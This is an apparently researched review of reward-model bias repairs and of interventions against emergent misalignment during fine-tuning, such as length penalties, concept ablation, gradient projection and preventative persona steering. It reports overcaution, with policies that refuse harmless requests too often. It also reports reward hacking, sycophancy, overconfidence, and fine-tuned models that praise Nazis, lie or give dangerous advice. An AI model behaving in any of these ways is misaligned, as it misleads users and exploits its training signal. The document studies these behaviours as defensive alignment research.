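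On the original RewardBench, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.293 to 0.023. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. When Huang and colleagues trained language models on preferences chosen by the calibrated scores, the models' length-adjusted win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the original scores.

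Fein and colleagues tested the calibration again under best-of-64 selection, on the five reward models above. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it worked as designed when they pooled the answers to all prompts, reducing the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

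### A pooled correlation of zero

A pooled correlation mixes differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Reward differences between prompts can be meaningless, because training on pairs constrains only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward for every answer to one prompt would not change the training loss.

The following example has two prompts with three answers each. The answers to prompt B are longer and happen to score five points higher.

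| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 300 | 2 | −2.5 |
| B | 300 | 7 | 2.5 |
| B | 400 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 500 | 7 | −0.5 |

Within each prompt, the original scores have no correlation with length. Across both prompts together, the correlation is 0.76, and a straight line fitted to all six points rises by 1.5 points per 100 words. Correcting the scores by subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but the correlation within each prompt becomes −0.93. The middle answer had the highest original score for both prompts, but it has the highest corrected score for neither. If it is the correct answer to both, the correction makes both selections wrong.

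The opposite error is also possible. Harder maths questions tend to need longer solutions, and if those solutions also score lower, the pooled line slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length. This may explain the results on grade-school maths, where the calibration left all five models favouring longer answers. In that test, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 questions, and each reward model picked one answer per question.

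| Reward model | Within-question correlation: original / projection / curve | Accuracy: original / projection / curve |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 / −0.005 / 0.015 | 32.8% / 36.4% / 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 / 0.001 / 0.146 | 71.5% / 71.3% / 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 / −0.007 / 0.112 | 68.3% / 68.5% / 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 / −0.008 / 0.134 | 71.9% / 71.9% / 71.3% |
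| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 / −0.013 / 0.074 | 65.8% / 65.7% / 66.2% |

With the curve, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The projection brought every correlation closer to zero except one that was already negligible, and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. That gain came entirely from the DeBERTa model. The other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, or about two questions, because they had almost no length bias within questions to correct.

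On AlpacaEval, the answers that four reward models selected after the projection beat their original selections in length-adjusted comparisons, but the AllenAI model's new selections won only 46.2% of the time.

The comparison may somewhat favor the projection. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the projection from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, so it captured differences within prompts, but they fitted the curve to scores pooled across prompts. In the six-answer example, subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting would make the fitted line flat and avoid the error. The curve also worked within prompts for the DeBERTa model, which had a strong within-prompt length bias, and Huang and colleagues' training gains came from comparing answers to the same prompt. The curve seems to go wrong mainly when a reward model has little length bias left, so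 that differences between prompts dominate the fit.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that nobody measured what else changed in the answers selected in these experiments. The AllenAI model's lost accuracy could therefore come from overcorrecting for length or from a shift to another cue.

### Several biases at once

If correcting one bias can expose another, an obvious response is to correct many together. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. They check each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then seeing whether the scores move as predicted. For one reward model, this led to six suspected biases:

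- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- covering more than the user asked
- assertive phrasing
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

To remove them, He and colleagues took pairs from human preference data, rewrote the rejected answer to include one of the six features, and fine-tuned three reward models to keep choosing the other answer. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, and on JudgeBench, which tests general ability. The middle figure in each cell is for models fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

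| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original / ordinary data / targeted data | JudgeBench: original / ordinary data / targeted data |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% / 74.8% / 77.8% | 58.6% / 59.4% / 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% / 76.2% / 78.7% | 63.5% / 61.6% / 62.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% / 77.6% / 78.0% | 70.7% / 71.5% / 70.3% |

Ordinary data also produced more than half of each improvement on RewardHackBench, so the targeted examples account for only part of it. The Skywork model improved least, and its score on the sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

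The fine-tuning could also teach the reward models a new shortcut, because He and colleagues add the suspect features only to rejected answers. A reward model could learn that padding or assertive phrasing signals a bad answer, which would repeat the overcorrection of length. Testing the models on correct answers that contain those features, like the verbose maths solutions, would show whether this had happened.

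## A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

In most tests, a repaired reward model scores or selects answers that another model has already written. But a policy trained on the reward model's scores may write answers unlike any in the test. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with and without a length penalty, then measured what else changed in their answers.

### Twelve training runs

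The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five from the projection experiments, and its weights stayed frozen. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty from its score:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the answer) / 100

They set the penalty strength λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each strength, each with a different random seed. The strongest penalty is large enough that an extra 34 tokens (words or parts of words) lower an answer's score by 2.7 points. A gap of that size corresponds to a 94% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

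Training used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The usual penalty for departing from the original model had a strength (β) of 0.02. Each run lasted 600 steps.

The researchers tested knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. On the trivia questions, each policy also gave the probability that its answer was right, and another language model checked the answers. In a separate test, the researchers challenged each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

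| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
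| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To compute the calibration error, the researchers group answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then average the gaps between each band's mean confidence and its share of right answers.

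Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy, but open-question accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4. The AUC also fell, which means the policy's stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Scaling that confidence down would not fix this, because the AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers.

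The policy became more overconfident mostly because it became less accurate. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from wrong answers that used to be right. The other 4 came from a slight rise in confidence, which should have fallen substantially.

The penalty also seems to have done far more damage in some of the four runs at λ = 8 than in others. A test of 1,000 questions measures one policy's accuracy to within about 3 points, but the interval for the average spans 29% to 52%, so the runs must have differed widely.

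### Short answers as a rival explanation

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. The runs without a penalty are good evidence that the penalty reduced accuracy, since the runs were designed to differ only in the penalty. But they do not show that accuracy fell because of a shift to confidence. Training a model to be brief might make its answers worse whatever else the reward favours.

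Research on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gives this explanation some support. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward that gives a correct answer 1 point minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer 0. Adding this simple length penalty often makes models perform worse, even though the reward is based on checking the final answer and so contains no learned preference for confident wording to exploit. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than a model needs.

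But shorter answers need not be less accurate. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the lost accuracy to poor reinforcement-learning technique, such as biased estimates of how much better one answer is than another. With those problems fixed, a simple length cutoff shortened output by over 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods. The effect of a length penalty also depends on how much pretraining the model has had. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a penalty applied after 50,000 pretraining steps produced a fast and accurate model, but the same penalty applied after 5,000 made training fail because the model had not yet learned to solve the task with fewer intermediate steps.

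These results carry over only partly to trivia questions, where the answer is usually a name or a date and there is little reasoning to cut. The stable multiple-choice score is also inconclusive, because those answers were single letters that the policy could not shorten, and recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it. Still, the score suggests that the policy kept its knowledge, which makes the drop on open questions harder to explain.

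Refusals are another possible explanation. A refusal would count as a wrong answer, and Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how often the policies declined to answer. They consider this explanation unlikely, but they cite an experiment by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty became overcautious and refused too often.

The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. Over any set of answers, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8 the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, so the figures cannot all cover the same answers. Perhaps some replies gave no usable confidence and counted as wrong, in which case part of the lost accuracy would come from failures to follow the format.

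A length penalty could plausibly increase confidence by discouraging hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so dropping it reduces the penalty by about 0.7 points at λ = 8. The same reward model had strongly favoured direct answers over hedged ones in the projection experiments, so both parts of the reward discourage hedging. Lamparth and colleagues propose testing whether the reward model gives higher scores to higher stated confidence when length is held fixed, but they did not run that test. It would also help to ask the unpenalised policies for equally short answers. If their accuracy also dropped to about 41%, brevity would be enough to explain the result.

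### A penalty larger than the bias

The experiment is also an unusual test of a repair because the length bias was small. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut every answer off at 256. A penalty of λ = 4 brought the length back to 188 tokens, close to the original 192, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be chance. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. On a milder reading, then, the penalty did little measurable damage when it roughly cancelled the bias and a lot when it went well past that point.

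Some developers use gentler length penalties. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes one that applies only as an answer nears the maximum length. The penalty in this experiment applied to every token, starting with the first.

The result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues trained only a limited set of added weights, and larger models may have better ways to shorten answers than dropping caveats. Miao and colleagues' experiment extends the finding to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where penalised policies also got worse late in training. But those policies became overcautious, almost the opposite of overconfident, and the researchers did not compare their number of refusals with an unpenalised policy's. The two experiments suggest that a length penalty can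 have side effects, but they do not show which ones to expect.

### No clear change in sycophancy

When challenged, the policies trained without a length penalty abandoned 58% of their correct answers, and those trained with the strongest penalty abandoned 60%. Judging by the separate intervals for the two rates, the true change could be between a fall of about 6 points and a rise of about 10, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model was already so sycophantic that training had little room to make it worse, but its rate was 65%, which left room for a rise of 35 points.

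Abandoning an answer is also only one kind of sycophancy. The researchers separately analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, perhaps because disagreeing tactfully takes more words. A length penalty might therefore favour such endorsements. However, when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the written answer. Nobody has tested whether a length penalty makes a model endorse bad behaviour more often.

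### The repair as a subtraction

To generalise from the experiment, Lamparth and colleagues describe a repair as an operation on the reward. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its stated confidence. Fitting the reward model's score R̃ to these features by least squares gives each feature a weight gᵢ, just as in the cow example. The standard repair for feature i subtracts its contribution:

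M(R̃) = R̃ − gᵢφᵢ

On the data used to estimate the weights, the subtraction sets the score's weight on the targeted feature to exactly zero and leaves its other weights unchanged. The refitted cow classifier, by contrast, shifted weight to another cue. A check of the repaired score on the same data will therefore always find that the repair worked and had no side effects. The length penalty has the same form, but the researchers chose its strength by hand.

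The side effects come from the policy, which trains on the new reward. The best policy for a reward R is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β)

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. The result therefore depends on which answers the starting model tends to write. If its short answers are usually its confident ones, rewarding brevity also produces confidence.

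Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the best policy for the repaired reward with the best policy for the original one. They ask whether the true reward (what people want) changed, and whether the average value of any other spurious feature shifted. A spurious feature is one that does not affect the expected true reward once the other features are known.

| True reward | No drift in other spurious features | Drift in at least one |
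|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using open-question accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the spurious feature. Both choices affect the classification. With multiple-choice accuracy as the true reward, the same policies would count as neutral substitution. Neither accuracy measure captures whether users prefer the shorter answers. Treating confidence as spurious is reasonable in that sounding sure does not make an answer right, but stated confidence carried useful information before the penalty (AUC 0.72).

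The classification also counts drift in either direction. If a length repair happened to make a policy less sycophantic, that change would count as drift, and as substitution if the true reward did not rise. This report uses "substitution" more narrowly, to mean that reliance on another shortcut increases.

### Four starting models and one test set

A fixed test set, such as a reward-model benchmark, contains prompts and answers collected in advance, but training can lead a policy to write answers very different from those in the test set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. For such answers, superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

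Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. This implied reward correlated only weakly with answer length on the original preference data, but substantially on the trained policy's answers. Even with a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 settings.

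Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed test set can reliably tell the outcomes of a repair apart. Let μ be the distribution of test prompts and answers, R the true reward and Φ the list of features. For any β > 0, there are four starting models and a single choice of μ, R̃, M, R and Φ such that:

- the joint distribution of (R̃, M(R̃), R, Φ) under μ is the same in all four cases, so any score B computed from it is also the same
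- the four trained policies show success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

The test results include R, so even someone who knew the true reward of every test answer could not predict which outcome would occur.

An example with two spurious features, length and confidence, shows why. Suppose the true reward is an answer's quality, and the reward model adds up all three:

R̃ = length + confidence + quality

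The repair removes length from the reward, leaving confidence + quality. In each starting model's answers, length, confidence and quality are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and confidence and quality are unrelated. The models differ only in how length correlates with the other two. Under the formula for the best policy, training shifts each quantity's mean by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 1, the means of confidence and quality before the repair are each 1 plus that quantity's correlation with length, and after the repair both are 1.

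| Starting model | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Confidence: unrepaired → repaired | Quality: unrepaired → repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

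In model C, long answers tend to be hedged and slightly better. The length bonus had been holding confidence down and pushing quality up, so removing it makes the policy more confident and less accurate, as in the experiment. The test set contains the same answers in all four cases and so gives the same results. (In the published proof, length and confidence have a positive correlation, so the second feature falls after the repair. The sign is reversed here to match the experiment.)

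The example also shows that drift is weak evidence of what the policy is exploiting. Confidence rises by 0.5 in model C because it is correlated with length, and it would rise by the same amount if the reward model gave confidence no weight. A policy can therefore become more confident without having found a new weakness in the reward model, although the phrase "redirected optimisation" might suggest that it has. With the car images, too, removing one cue could expose errors from the other without any new reliance on it.

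### Limits of the impossibility result

The theorem makes sense because the result of training depends on the starting model, so a test set that contains no information about that model cannot predict the result. If the test answers came from the starting model and β were known, one could estimate the result without training by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). But this works poorly when optimisation is strong. With β = 0.02, an answer that scores one point higher gets about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on a single answer.

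Fixed benchmarks still give useful information about which reward models are better overall, even though they cannot guarantee that a particular repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when they were used to select the best of many answers, and 0.61 when they were used to train a policy.

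Ranking tests also don't measure the size of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the ranking of answers and the accuracy stay the same. But halving the scores has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model. A change in some other feature after a repair might therefore reflect this weaker training rather than a shift between features.

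The choice of test data can determine whether a repair rewards or penalizes length. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that depends on both length and length squared, so its slope differs between short and long answers. When they estimated the slope on unusually short answers, it was −1.4, so subtracting it rewarded length. On answers of average length, the slope was 1, so subtracting it penalized length. With the same reward model and starting model, the first repair raised the true reward by 0.14 and the second lowered it by 0.10.

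### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem shows that we can classify a repair correctly by measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature on answers from two policies, one trained with the repair and one without. The proof is short because these measurements define the categories. The theorem is hard to apply, though, because someone must name the spurious features in advance. They must also have a way to measure the true reward, and people use reward models because that is hard to do directly.

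The classification also uses only averages. Suppose a policy is 90% confident in its right answers and 70% confident in its wrong ones. If it is right half the time and training swaps the two figures, its average confidence stays at 80%. The classification would show no drift, even though the policy would now state more confidence in its wrong answers. In the experiment, the AUC showed a change of this kind that the average understated.

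### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of those five failures appeared only in the re-evaluation of reward-model corrections. Another twelve reported better results on answers from trained or selected policies but did not measure drift across a stated set of features. The remaining thirteen either did not measure or did not isolate the repair's effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own answers.

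Some of the 30 repairs may still have worked, because a repair can succeed without anyone checking for every side effect. Most of the works also predate the standard. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to meeting it. Its method raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, and the researchers also tracked answer length and refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points when the reward model selected the best of several answers. That increase looks small, but the researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

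Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found more worrying cases when they balanced their training data so that long and short answers won equally often. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model had relied heavily on length and learned little in its place. On another dataset, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, yet the resulting policy won just 44% of comparisons against one trained normally. Overcorrection cannot easily explain that loss, because the length bias hardly changed. Balancing the data may have removed useful information or shifted the policy to another cue.

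Fixed tests can still catch some failures. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, gave less weight to training examples that seemed to teach a reward model unwanted preferences about style. The model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced this to examples in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. With less weight on those examples, the model began to favour refusing harmless requests. The drop was visible because the benchmark happened to include such requests.

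Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have repaired a reward model should:

- use it to train a policy briefly, or to select the best of several answers, and compare the results with those from the unrepaired reward model
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, along with true quality as judged by something independent of the reward
- report how widely the scores spread before and after the repair
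- repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models
- try the repair at partial strength if quality falls.

The last check distinguishes two kinds of overcorrection. If a weaker version beats no repair, the original repair was too strong. If no strength helps, the repair is probably removing information the policy needs. In the length experiment, neither strength improved accuracy on open questions, but the researchers did not try a penalty below 4.

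These checks are still needed when several biases are corrected together, because a policy can drift along a feature that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. The relevant features can be hard to anticipate. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran an automated audit of Skywork-Llama-8B and found that the model rewarded made-up supporting details, a fabricated quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words.

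## Unwanted concepts blocked during fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried blocking or supplying an unwanted concept inside a language model during fine-tuning. Unlike a length penalty, which changes what training rewards, this changes what the model can use while it learns. Because fine-tuning changes the network itself, the model can learn another way to produce the blocked behaviour. There was less scope for such substitution in the ablation experiments, where the language model stayed frozen and only a final classifier could adapt.

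### From insecure code to bad behaviour elsewhere

Most of these experiments try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained hidden security flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

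When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate during pretraining. A malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, along with its other behaviours.

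*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning. Every training example combines a narrow task (writing insecure code) with a malicious persona, and the model can fit the data by adopting the persona. A repair is therefore meant to produce a model that still writes insecure code but behaves normally elsewhere. Researchers measure performance on the narrow task to check that the repair has not simply stopped the model from learning.

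### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. Applied to emergent misalignment, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally, so that it becomes misaligned, and compare its activations with the original model's.
2. Look for directions that represent the unwanted concept, using either the features of a sparse autoencoder or principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.
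3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, projecting those directions out of its activations throughout.
4. After training, stop removing the directions and use the model normally.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT's results on a coding model with 32 billion parameters with those of two methods that alter the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. One removes a direction found from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. The other, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the main pattern in each weight update, uvᵀ. It then starts again and removes that pattern from every gradient g:

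g → g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

This leaves the model's existing use of the concept alone and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. The table counts misaligned answers to general questions and excludes incoherent ones.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
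| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With principal components, CAFT reduced misalignment by a factor of eight. It also lost about a sixth of the increase in insecure code that ordinary fine-tuning had produced over the original model's rate of 39.9% of test prompts. With a sparse autoencoder, CAFT lost less of that increase but removed only 40% of the misalignment.

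Ablation did worse on a task with a political shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, chosen so that 70% of the documents leaned right and the rest were neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Ablating a direction during training, as in CAFT, reduced it only to 0.459, while GRASP reduced it to 0.397. The results do not show whether the remaining increase came from incomplete removal or from the model learning the lean in another way. All versions also gave worse financial advice than the original model.

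*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking features related to artefacts during fine-tuning improved a clinical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The model could still have shifted to other artefacts, though.

### Blocking, adding and subtracting

A small example shows why blocking a direction might work at first and then fail. Suppose that fitting the training data requires raising a "bad persona" score from 0 to 1. Training can raise the score through a known direction or a second one, which it strengthens one-ninth as fast. Ordinary training would then end with the known direction contributing 0.9 and the second contributing 0.1. Suppose also that one epoch of ordinary training raises the score to 0.99.

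If researchers block the known direction, only the slow direction can grow, reaching 0.37 after one epoch and 0.90 after five. This is the same substitution as in the regression without the grass column, except that it takes time.

Alternatively, they can add 1 to the score through the known direction during training. The model can then fit the data without learning the persona, so neither direction grows, and the score returns to 0 when they remove the addition. Chen and colleagues (2025) call this preventative steering. Pope and Sydnor's remedy for regressions works on the same principle.

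| During training | Learned through the known direction | Learned through the other | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Known direction blocked, 1 epoch | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Known direction blocked, 5 epochs | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 added | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 subtracted | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

Subtracting the persona during training, as in the last row, can increase misalignment because the model has to learn twice as much of the persona to fit the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found this effect when they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to 50% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from about 19% to 28% in one with 32 billion. Steering in random directions did not raise misalignment.

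### Misalignment that returned

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide the most direct test of whether blocking leads to substitution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and compared it with the original model to find sparse-autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then started again from the original model, with an added penalty:

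loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,original)²

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k. The penalty applies only when a feature becomes more active than in the original model. For features that become less active with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

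With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then looked for the new route:

- They froze all the layers after the blocked one. Misalignment still returned, so it did not depend on changes in later layers.
- While the model generated answers, they replaced its activations at the blocked layer with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the signal was already present at that layer.
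- They repeated the feature search and found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during long training than blocking the first set alone.

This is strong evidence of substitution, although it does not show how much of the returning behaviour each new feature accounted for. Nadaf recounts that Chen and colleagues had already met the same problem when they penalised a trait's direction during training and the model learned the trait along other directions.

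The labelled-direction method in the table above may be another case, since misalignment rose from 0.6% to 3.3% in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say the model found new directions for the persona. But performance on the narrow task also rose by 15 points in that epoch, so the low misalignment rate after one epoch may partly reflect unfinished training.

Nadaf found no such return after a stricter intervention. He extracted a small subspace from Qwen2.5-14B by giving it identical answers attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. Projecting out this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and misalignment did not come back in a second epoch. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

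But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. If the projection prevents the model from learning the bad behaviour, there is nothing to reroute. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character. He did not test the model's general capabilities under the projection, and the narrow-task score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so the experiment does not show what else the model lost.

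He also tried removing the subspace from the gradient instead of the activations, which left misalignment at 26.6%. GRASP's success with gradients is compatible with this result because it takes its directions from the weight updates, and these may differ from the directions along which a persona can be detected in the activations.

### Adding the persona during training

A persona vector is a model's average activation when prompted to show a trait minus its average activation when prompted to do the opposite. Preventative steering adds a multiple of this vector, αe, to the activations during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards.

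In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested steering with an "evil" vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning with and without steering.

| Training data | General questions | Questions from the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
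| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%. It preserved the narrow behaviour only for code, perhaps because a model can write insecure code without an evil persona more easily than it can give harmful advice without one. When the vector already produces the behaviour in the training data, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model to learn that behaviour, whether or not the experimenters want the model to learn it.

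Steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Training without steering raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. Steering with a weak evil vector during training left accuracy at 66.0%, and a strong one reduced it to 38.3%.

Legitimate training, such as teaching a model new facts, may also make it more likely to make things up. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering kept hallucination at its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training gave the same level of hallucination but only 37% accuracy.

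Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, which tested three models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination raised trait scores to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain the difference. The remaining behaviour could come from a vector that was too weak or from a route the vector did not cover, and these scores cannot distinguish the two.

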